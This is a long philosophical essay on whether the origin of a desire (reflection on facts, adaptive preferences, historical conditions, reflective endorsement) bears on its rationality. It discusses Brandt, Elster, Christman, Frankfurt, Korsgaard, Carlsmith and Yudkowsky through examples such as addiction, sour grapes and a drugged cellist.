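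Facts can weaken an intrinsic desire by undoing the associations behind it. The woman who fears dogs can keep reminding herself how the spaniel next door differs from the terrier. Brandt identified four kinds of mistaken desire, which Piper describes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*:

1. Some desires depend on false beliefs. A student wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be rich, when they care more that he is happy.
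2. Advertising or culture produces some desires without any experience of the thing itself. Someone may look down on a low-prestige job that they would enjoy.
3. Some come from untypical cases, like the fear of dogs.
4. Some come from severe deprivation early in life. A child who grows up poor may spend the rest of their life accumulating money.

As it stands, the student wants the job only as a means, so Brandt's test would apply only if he came to want the job for itself.

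Brandt counts a desire with one of these histories as irrational only if the facts would weaken it. He considered a broader rule that would count a desire as irrational if reminders of how it was conditioned could conceivably weaken it. He rejected that rule because it would count a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother, and "virtually all learned likes and desires" as irrational (quoted in Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*). The broader rule is close to an origin filter in the learned sense. Brandt's own test is much more lenient, and the employee who befriended a colleague to get a promotion passes it if he can think about that history as vividly as he likes and still want his friend to be well.

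Piper objects that Brandt hasn't separated desires that would fade from those that conceivably could, since both cases involve an imaginary course of reflection. This seems too harsh. A steel mug could conceivably break if someone dropped it on a carpet, but a thin glass mug probably would, and we can know this without dropping either. Piper is more convincing in doubting whether we can predict how reflection would affect desires. Someone who thinks hard about their early poverty may want wealth even more, because they feel proud of how far they have come.

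### Cravings that facts don't weaken

If a desire is rational whenever it persists in someone who knows the facts, the most stubborn desires are all rational. Sennett gives the example of an alcoholic who has lost his job, family and friends, knows exactly why, and still craves a drink. Brandt accepted this result, writing that some desires resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that these count as rational. By this standard, the man in Allport's example who understood his phobia and remained afraid would have a rational fear.

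Brandt can't reply that the alcoholic has overlooked some relevant fact because, as Piper points out, Brandt counts information as relevant only if it affects the desire. If medical reports about liver damage leave the craving as strong as before, then on his account they are irrelevant to whether the craving is rational.

The philosopher Norman Daniels suggested treating clearly mistaken desires with stronger methods than reflection. But drugs or a system of rewards could probably weaken a love of music too, so someone would first have to decide which desires were mistaken, and Brandt's test was supposed to settle that. Sennett offers a more modest change, which is to count desires as irrational if the facts would weaken them, rational if the facts would create or strengthen them, and neither if the facts wouldn't affect them. The craving would then no longer count as rational, but neither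 would any love of music that the facts didn't affect.

A better reply for Brandt is that a desire can be harmful without being mistaken. Hubin mentions a wish to watch the late show every night, which a person might have reason to resist because it interferes with things they care about more. The alcoholic has a much stronger reason of the same kind. This reply accounts for his case, but his reason comes from his love for his family and has little to do with the history of the craving.

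Brandt's test can also fail in the opposite direction, by removing desires that have nothing wrong with them. Hubin describes someone who wants tripe for dinner but would lose the desire after repeatedly picturing where tripe comes from, and someone who wants to spend their life with another person but couldn't keep wanting that if they knew every thought the other person had ever had. The first may only be squeamish and the second insecure. Hubin concludes that what matters is whether a desire should survive the facts, rather than whether it would. He is probably right, but we need some standard besides the test to say which desires should survive.

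### Does it matter how a person pictures the facts?

In 1988 the philosopher David Velleman raised a related objection. A person can learn the same fact through words, photographs or a diagram, and each may affect their desires differently. If so, there may be no single answer to whether a person would keep a desire after learning the facts.

Small changes of wording can change people's evaluations. Geurts, in *Goodness*, describes an experiment in which one group rated minced beef described as "75% lean" and another rated beef with the equivalent description "25% fat". The first group gave higher ratings for quality and taste. The difference shrank when people had tasted the beef, but it didn't disappear. Similarly, *What is Mental Imagery?* argues that clinicians can learn something about a distressing thought's impact from whether it comes as a picture or in words, beyond what they learn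 from its content.

If Brandt required a desire to survive every accurate way of presenting the facts, hardly any would pass. A surgeon's photographs, for example, might put a patient off an operation that she has every reason to want. If he required a desire to survive only one presentation, nearly all would pass. His best option is probably to have the person go through many presentations, along with direct experience where possible, and see where the desire settles. The beef experiment gives this some support, because tasting the beef reduced the effect of the wording. This test would give a clear result only for desires that settle in the same place whatever the order of presentation.

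### Sour grapes

Some histories are suspect because they leave people wanting too little. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster calls such preferences adaptive because they have changed to fit what is available. In the title chapter of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, he uses them to raise a problem for utilitarians. If all that counts is whether people get what they want, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

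Fitting one's desires to one's circumstances isn't always a mistake. Suppose a pianist loses the use of one hand, decides that she still wants music in her life, and sets out to develop a love of singing. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it. By contrast, the preface to *Sour Grapes* says that "the fox is no Buddhist", because he doesn't want to bring his desires into line with the world and the change happens "behind his back".

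Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never explains this difference properly. The fox's preference formed unconsciously, but so do most preferences. Hardly anyone sets out to become hungry or sleepy. Colburn proposes instead that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person can't be aware of what explains them. This fits the examples well. Someone who learns what causes hunger still wants to eat, and the pianist has known all along why she took up singing. But the fox could hardly go on thinking that the grapes were sour if he realised that he thought so only because they were out of reach.

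An origin filter gives the wrong result in both cases. The pianist took up singing deliberately, as a means to a life with music in it, so a filter that removes desires adopted as deliberate means would discard her love of singing even after she had come to enjoy it for itself. The same filter would keep the fox's indifference, because he never adopted it as a means to anything. It also couldn't restore his desire for the grapes, since it only removes desires. Brandt's test does better because he allowed that vivid reflection can produce desires as well as remove them. If the fox pictured the ripe grapes clearly enough, he would probably want them again.

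The two approaches disagree about adaptation that has become permanent. Suppose a girl's parents refuse to let her go to university and she persuades herself that physics is dull. At seventy she watches lectures, reads about the planets and feels no interest. Learning the facts does not change her indifference, so by Brandt's test it is not irrational. Elster could still say that she has lost something, because she would probably have loved physics if her parents had let her study it.

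### A process the person would have resisted

John Christman proposed judging a desire by what the person would have thought of the process that produced it. His 1991 test has three conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire, roughly meaning that it is their own, if:

1. They didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention.
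2. Their lack of resistance wasn't due to something that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

*Autonomy and History* (Weimer 2014) reports that many philosophers agree an autonomous desire must have the right sort of history, by which they usually mean proper origins. In Christman's version, beginning as a means does not by itself make a desire less autonomous. The employee would surely not have objected to growing fond of his colleague, and a woman who joins a choir to meet people would be glad to discover a love of singing.

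Christman's conditions give odd results when a person changes for the better. Suppose a young man's family taught him to despise people of another religion. The army makes him share a room with one of them, and over a year they become close friends. If he had foreseen the friendship, he would have asked for another room, so it seems to fail the first condition. A defender could say that his earlier reflection wasn't rational, but the third condition requires only minimal rationality, and prejudiced people can reason quite well from their prejudices.

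The obvious remedy is to ask him now, when he is grateful for that year. Christman's later work moves in this direction. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) discusses it under the heading of "non-alienation", meaning that a person can look back on how a desire developed without feeling that it is foreign to them. However, successful indoctrination also leaves people grateful for it. *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun 1999) therefore requires that a person's values have a history free of coercion and manipulation. That rules out indoctrination, but it may also rule out much of ordinary childhood, since parents routinely make children share toys and apologise.

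### Drugs and upbringing

Derek Parfit described a desire with a much worse history. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, and you then wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if you go an hour without an injection. You have a lifetime's supply, and the injections give you no pleasure and do you no harm. Parfit thought it implausible that the addiction would make your life better.

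On the simplest theory that well-being consists in getting what one wants, it would. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, states such a theory, on which satisfying a desire for something for its own sake is worth as much as the desire is intense. If the craving has an intensity of 10, a year of injections is worth

365 × 10 = 3,650

A weekly dinner with a friend, wanted with an intensity of 20, is worth 52 × 20 = 1,040. So the addiction would contribute more than three times as much to your life as the dinners.

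Heathwood leaves Parfit's case aside but defends the theory against milder cases, such as that of a sleepless man who wants a gadget only because he has watched hours of advertising. Heathwood thinks having the gadget is good for the man if he is still pleased with it when it arrives. He writes that an objectionable process is "not on its own enough to make the desire itself defective". He also thinks that saying the man doesn't "really" want the gadget can only mean that this desire conflicts with many of his other desires.

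Brandt's test doesn't exclude the addiction either. If the craving is purely chemical, no fact will weaken it. The craving also isn't adaptive in Elster's sense, since you know where it came from. Only Christman's test clearly excludes it, because almost anyone would have resisted the first injection.

It is hard to tell from this case how much the history matters, because the injections are also worthless. A better comparison would keep the object of the desire the same. Suppose Anna wakes up longing to play the cello because someone drugged her drink the night before, while Beth loves the cello because her parents sent her to lessons when she was four. Neither chose to become a cellist, and each would now be miserable without her instrument.

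Anna's desire isn't her own by Christman's test. Beth's case is less clear, because a child of four can't reflect on how her desires are developing. We could imagine her reflecting with an adult's abilities, but she would also need values to judge by. She might have preferred to play outside if she judged by the values she had at four. She will approve of the lessons if she judges by her present values, but Anna may also approve of the drug by hers.

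Even if both approve, their cases still differ. Many children take lessons and give up, so the fact that Beth came to love the cello is some evidence that it suits her. The drug would have worked on anyone, and could as easily have made Anna want to count lampposts. On the first morning, she therefore has good reason to distrust her desire and to be slow to give up her job for it. But if she takes lessons, finds out what practising is like, hears about the drug, and still loves playing ten years later, she has had most of the chances to lose interest that Beth had. Drugging her was a serious wrong, but taking the cello away would not undo it.

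The same reasoning applies to some upbringings. If parents punish every doubt about the family's religion, their children have little chance to find out whether it suits them. Those children have a reason to examine their faith carefully as adults, though some who do will keep it.

### The six test values

The three approaches give these results for the six test values:

| Value | Would the facts weaken it? (Brandt) | Has it shrunk to fit what was available? (Elster) | Would the person have resisted its development? (Christman) |
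|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Rarely | Sometimes, in lonely people | Rarely |
| Fairness | Rarely | Often, in people used to getting less | Rarely |
| Curiosity | Rarely | Sometimes, in people denied an education | Rarely |
| Beauty | Sometimes, if it follows fashion | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Relief from pain | No | Rarely | It is innate, so there was little to resist |
| Love of money | Perhaps, if it comes from early poverty | Rarely | Often |

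These are judgments about typical people, and nobody has applied Brandt's procedure to the six values. Friendship, curiosity and relief from pain do well on all three approaches, even though each probably began as a means in the evolutionary sense.

Brandt's and Elster's approaches can disagree about a person's idea of a fair share. A forager with a bad leg, whom nobody else will work with, may come to believe that he deserves only one unit of food in twelve. If he has believed this since childhood, learning the facts may not change his mind, in which case the belief passes Brandt's test. On Elster's approach, the belief is suspect because he formed it only when he couldn't get more.

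Brandt and Christman assess the love of money differently. A miser who grew up hungry has the kind of history Brandt meant by early deprivation. But if years of reflection on his full bank account don't make him want money any less, Brandt has to call the desire rational. Christman can ask how the miser would have felt at twenty if he had foreseen himself sitting in a cold house to save on fuel. Many people would have been horrified, but few would be horrified to learn that they were going to love their friends. This may be another reason the love of money seems easier to give up than friendship.

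Christman's approach is less convincing for the mother in Allport's example, who didn't want her child. If someone had told her during the pregnancy that she would one day give up her money and reputation for a criminal son, she might have done everything she could to avoid becoming that person. Her love would then fail Christman's 1991 test. It would easily pass Brandt's, because she has known the facts for years and still stands by her son.

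## Can endorsement on reflection replace origin as the test?

If the mother in Allport's example thinks about how her love for her son began and what she has given up for it, and is still glad that she loves him, that seems a good reason to go on loving him, whatever she would have said before he was born.

Her case suggests a different test, reflective endorsement, which a desire passes if the person still approves of having it when fully informed about it and its history. Brandt's test requires only that a desire persist once the person knows the facts, so an alcoholic's stubborn craving counts as rational. The same craving fails the reflective endorsement test if the alcoholic wishes he didn't have it, whether or not it began with a mistake.

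### Wanting to have a desire

In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt defines a second-order desire as a desire to have or lack some other desire. He compares three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The first hates the craving, fights it and always loses. The second doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, and puts animals and very young children in the same class. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade.

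A person can want to have a desire without approving of it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving in order to understand her patients, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt therefore uses a separate term, second-order volition, for wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain, rather than his craving, to determine what he does. Frankfurt thinks this makes the desire to abstain more truly the addict's own, so the addict can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will.

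Frankfurt was trying to explain what it means for a person's will to be free, and he sets almost no standard for approval. He writes that people can form second-order volitions carelessly, without seriously considering what is at stake. The willing addict may never have thought about what else he could do with his life. If we use approval to decide which desires a person keeps, it has to be better informed.

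### Explaining a value and then judging it

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) describes a method in which we first find the true explanation of why we have moral feelings, and then ask whether we have reason to accept their claims on us. Some explanations would make us reject those claims. Bernard Mandeville had suggested, ironically, that politicians invented virtue to control people. Korsgaard thinks that people who believed this would no longer feel committed to morality, since few would give up what they most want to suit a politician.

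Korsgaard finds a more encouraging explanation in David Hume, who traced moral feelings to sympathy. Hume thought that when the moral sense examined its own "rise and origin" it would approve of what it found, and so grow stronger. He thought reasoning did worse, because the more we reason about whether reasoning leads to the truth, the less confident we become. Korsgaard's own view is closer to Kant's. She holds that our ability to reflect on what we do gives us authority over ourselves, and that moral claims get their force from this authority.

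Hume's check is stricter than the proposal needs to be, because a person can approve of a value without approving of its source. Sympathy is a pleasant source for morality, but natural selection works largely through early deaths, and a kind person could deplore it and still be glad to be kind. Similarly, two people who became friends in a prison camp can treasure the friendship and still wish that the camp had never existed.

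Only the wide form of Rawls's reflective equilibrium requires people to consider the history of their values. In that form, someone who has read about the banker's paradox has to decide what it means for their view of friendship, and can keep that view if it still fits everything else they accept. The narrow form requires only that a person's principles fit their considered judgments, so someone could reach it without knowing where any of those judgments came from.

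Yudkowsky makes endorsement part of extrapolated volition. A person's volition should include only the desires that the person would want included, and he puts this question before the question of what the volition recommends. He also denies that explaining a value is enough to discredit it. Whatever someone says we should care about, a human brain produced the statement, and the statement has a physical explanation. He writes that this "does not devalue" the thing they care about. He is right that merely having a cause can't count against a value, because the belief that causes discredit values has a cause too. But a particular cause can still matter to the person who learns of it, as it would if someone learned that a value came from Mandeville's politicians.

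### The standards have a history too

A person who approves of friendship probably does so partly because they value kindness and loyalty, which are as likely as friendship to have evolved because they were useful. At the end of *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky judges evolution's single goal of spreading genes by people's tastes for novelty, complexity, elegance and challenge, and finds it dull. He admits that these tastes also came from evolution, but doesn't think that matters.

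Korsgaard reconstructs an argument for that answer from the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson. Hutcheson imagined a critic who points out that we approve of a moral sense that favours benevolence and would deplore one that favoured malice. If we are judging by the benevolent moral sense itself, this approval seems trivial. Hutcheson replied that we can judge the moral sense only by its own standards, by our concern for others or by our own interests. Without any of these standards, we can't ask whether anything is good.

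The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but they need other planks to stand on while they do it. Similarly, people who revise their values have to rely on other values. This includes someone who tests values by their origin, since that person relies on a wish to be consistent.

But having to start somewhere doesn't make every starting point equally good. Approval means more when it comes from a part of the person that could easily have disapproved. Korsgaard recalls an old joke about a child who is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he hates it. A miser could be glad not to be generous for the same kind of reason.

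Self-interest, for example, could easily give someone a reason to object to honesty. Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who cheats only when his cheating won't damage the system that everyone relies on. On Korsgaard's reading, Hume replies that people can't help absorbing what others think of them, so even a secret cheat will tend to dislike himself, because he knows how others would feel if they found out. If this is right, self-interest gives honesty some support that isn't circular, though it won't persuade a knave hardened enough to feel nothing.

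The test also risks an infinite regress. If a desire needs the approval of a second-order desire, the second-order desire may need the approval of a third-order one, and so on. Frankfurt saw no theoretical limit to the series, but thought a person could end it without being arbitrary. A man who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has made a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher levels, so no further question arises about whether he approves of it at those levels.

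Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this only forbids the next question, and doesn't explain why the man's second-order volition in particular should represent him. Frankfurt later conceded that his idea of a decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", according to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. In his later account, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* covers, identifying with a desire is a decision, like deciding to stop checking a sum after adding it up several times because you expect another check to give the same total.

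This gives the man a reason to stop, which the first account did not. But a sum has a correct total, and repeated checks are likely to find it. A person's repeated approval of a desire shows only that the approval is stable. Stability may be enough for the proposal, as long as the person would have reached the same result from a different starting point.

### When the order of the questions decides the answer

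A person with conflicting values may not. Suppose Clara loves her friends and the music she plays with them. She sought out the friends because she needed help in a new city, and took up music to meet people. She has also developed a wish for purity, meaning she wants to be rid of every desire that began as a means.

Clara's friendships and her love of music each give her reason to keep the other. Her wish for purity gives her reason to reject both. Her friendships give her reason to reject the wish for purity, because acting on it would mean abandoning her friends, while her love of music gives her no reason to keep or reject it. Clara now considers her desires one at a time. She drops whatever each desire gives her reason to reject, and she no longer uses a dropped desire to judge the others.

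If she consults purity before friendship, she loses her friendships and her music, and then nothing remains that could object to purity. If she consults friendship before purity, she drops the wish for purity and keeps the other two. Three of the six possible orders lead to each result. She could also consult all three desires at once, but then she needs a rule for combining their verdicts:

| How Clara decides | What she keeps |
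|---|---|
| One at a time, purity before friendship | Purity |
| One at a time, friendship before purity | Friendship and music |
| All at once, and one objection removes a desire | Nothing |
| All at once, and a desire goes if more desires object to it than support it | Friendship and music |

Clara already knows all the relevant facts, so learning more wouldn't settle the matter. She also can't tell from the result that she has gone wrong, because none of her remaining desires gives her a reason to reject another.

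She could give more weight to the desires she feels most strongly, which would probably save her friends, but the same rule would favor the alcoholic's craving. A better idea is to let her see all the possible results before she begins and choose among them. Arbital suggests something similar for a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could give them whatever they would pick if they had to choose among all three. We could also explain that their preferences run in a circle and see what they ask for, but their request might depend on the explanation.

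Clara would almost certainly choose the result that includes her friends. It would be reasonable for her to rely on the values she has before the procedure starts, but then she would not have learned from the procedure what to value.

### Which ideal self?

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more general version of this argument while examining the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. He thinks human values are too tangled up with beliefs and habits of thought for us to easily add knowledge and leave a person's goals unchanged, as we could if the goals were a fixed list stored in the person's head. The result depends on the procedure used to idealise the person, so we need to know which procedures improve a person's values and which merely replace them.

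One of his examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her ideal self has read everything, then that self is an egoist. After reading the novel, she would say it had opened her eyes, but now she might call its effect brainwashing.

One of several ways Carlsmith considers for choosing a procedure is to pick the one that gives people full information. But if facts can't tell people what to want for its own sake, full information won't resolve a conflict like Clara's. The order in which someone learns things might also affect which values they end up with. And a being that knew everything would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons the present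 Carlsmith can't understand. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies, but he can't tell whether he is missing something wonderful.

Yudkowsky suggested that in such cases, if our distant future selves would be horrified by something, we should take that as a serious warning even if we can't follow their reasons. He thought we should demand much more before doing something merely because they recommend it. By this rule, a distant self would need a much stronger case to persuade us to discard friendship than to persuade us to keep it.

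People could instead choose the procedure they already favour. But they may be as undecided about procedures as about anything else, and Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why a desire about desires should outrank other desires. Arbital includes greater self-control in extrapolation, but similarly leaves open which parts of a person should control which others. The remaining possibility is to use whatever procedure the idealised person would favour. This is circular, and far too many procedures would pass, including brainwashing someone into caring only about paperclips, because that person would be grateful for it afterwards.

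Carlsmith concludes that no ideal self has automatic authority over us. We can treat such selves as advisers, but we have to decide how far to trust each one, and he thinks these decisions partly create our values. When a friend worried that his idealised self might turn out to be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self.

But he doesn't think that anything goes. Few of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure doing so would be a mistake for him. Many people could probably say the same about giving up all their friends.

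One argument for trusting reflection anyway is that if all good procedures lead to the same values, people who refuse to follow one will miss out. If the procedures lead to different values, no outcome is better than another, so people lose nothing by following one. One reader objected that people with firm convictions do have something to lose, since a procedure might take away what they think worth fighting for. Carlsmith found this plausible and added that people who are unsure of their values may also have reason to be cautious. He later asked whether different people's values would end up close together even after reflection.

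### Does learning a desire's origin change what people endorse?

Learning where a desire came from sometimes changes a person's mind about it. In an example from Arbital, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they do it out of the goodness of their heart. If they could see a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. Carlsmith gives a similar example of a woman, Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice.

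In both examples the person discovers a motive that still drives them. Suppose Betty learns instead that she joined the cause ten years ago to impress Beatrice, but has long since come to care about it for its own sake. She might be amused or a little embarrassed, but she would have much less reason to leave. Mandeville's story is disturbing instead because somebody else is using virtue to control us. Someone who hears the usual evolutionary explanations of friendship learns of no hidden motive in themselves and of nobody taking advantage of them.

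Some people may still feel differently about friendship after learning its origin. *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary on Korsgaard, argues that whatever reflection reveals about our beliefs and intentions, we always have a new decision to make. Two people could learn the same facts and respond differently without either having misunderstood them.

Biologists who can explain parental love in detail don't seem to love their children less than other parents do. This is weak evidence that people still endorse a value after learning its origin, because people who find such explanations upsetting might avoid becoming biologists, and affection can continue after approval has weakened.

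An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could ask people how glad they are to have some value, such as a love of their home town, and then give each person one of three explanations for it: that such attachments helped their ancestors survive, that they learned the attachment through pleasant experiences, or that a tourist board cultivated it through advertising. They would ask again immediately and after several months, and record how often people visited the town. If origin as such matters to people, all three explanations should reduce how glad they are to have the value. If people mainly object to someone else's hidden purposes, only the advertising explanation should have much effect.

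### Approval that someone else produced

Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom another person deliberately got addicted. He holds that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people can each be fully responsible for turning on a light if each flips a switch that would have been enough on its own. On his account, a will can be someone's own even if another person planned it.

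This is harder to accept when the planner also produced the approval. Suppose a cult leader gives a woman a drug that makes her adore him and feel glad that she does. He then tells her exactly what he did, and she thanks him because she now believes he rescued her from an empty life. She is fully informed about her desire and its history and approves of both, so the adoration passes the test.

Disregarding any approval that has the same source as the desire would remove the adoration, but it would also remove parental love, because evolution probably gave parents both their love for their children and much of their approval of that love. The rule would again be an origin filter, applied to approval instead of desire.

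Carlsmith discusses another possible rule, distrusting any influence that would have worked whatever its content. The drug could have made the woman adore anyone, so the rule excludes it. But children also become attached to whatever town and family they grow up in, and few people would want to give up those attachments.

A more promising difference is that the drug stopped the woman's other values from having any effect. Her friends, opinions and plans would otherwise have given her reasons to object to the leader. A small child who comes to love its parents has few earlier convictions for that love to override, and can question it later, as some children do. So we could count a person's approval of a desire only if they can compare that desire with the other things they care about. The woman's approval doesn't count while the drug prevents this. If the drug wears off, she sees her old friends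 again, and she still admires the leader years later, her approval deserves much more weight, as Anna's does when she still loves the cello after ten years.

The endorsement test therefore needs to limit how a desire can be acquired. A drugged follower and a sincere convert might answer every question the same way, and we may have to know what happened to them to tell them apart. But this limit does not depend on whether a desire began as a means, and Clara's friendships easily satisfy it.

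The case is hardest if the drug leaves the woman with none of her earlier values. Christman's historical test would still exclude the adoration, since she would have resisted the drug if she had known about it. But if Hutcheson is right that we can judge only from points of view we have, she no longer has one from which the adoration looks like a mistake, though her sister does. Yudkowsky advises people not to override a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees, because we are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He allows exceptions, such as parents and children, and the sister could reasonably think this is another.
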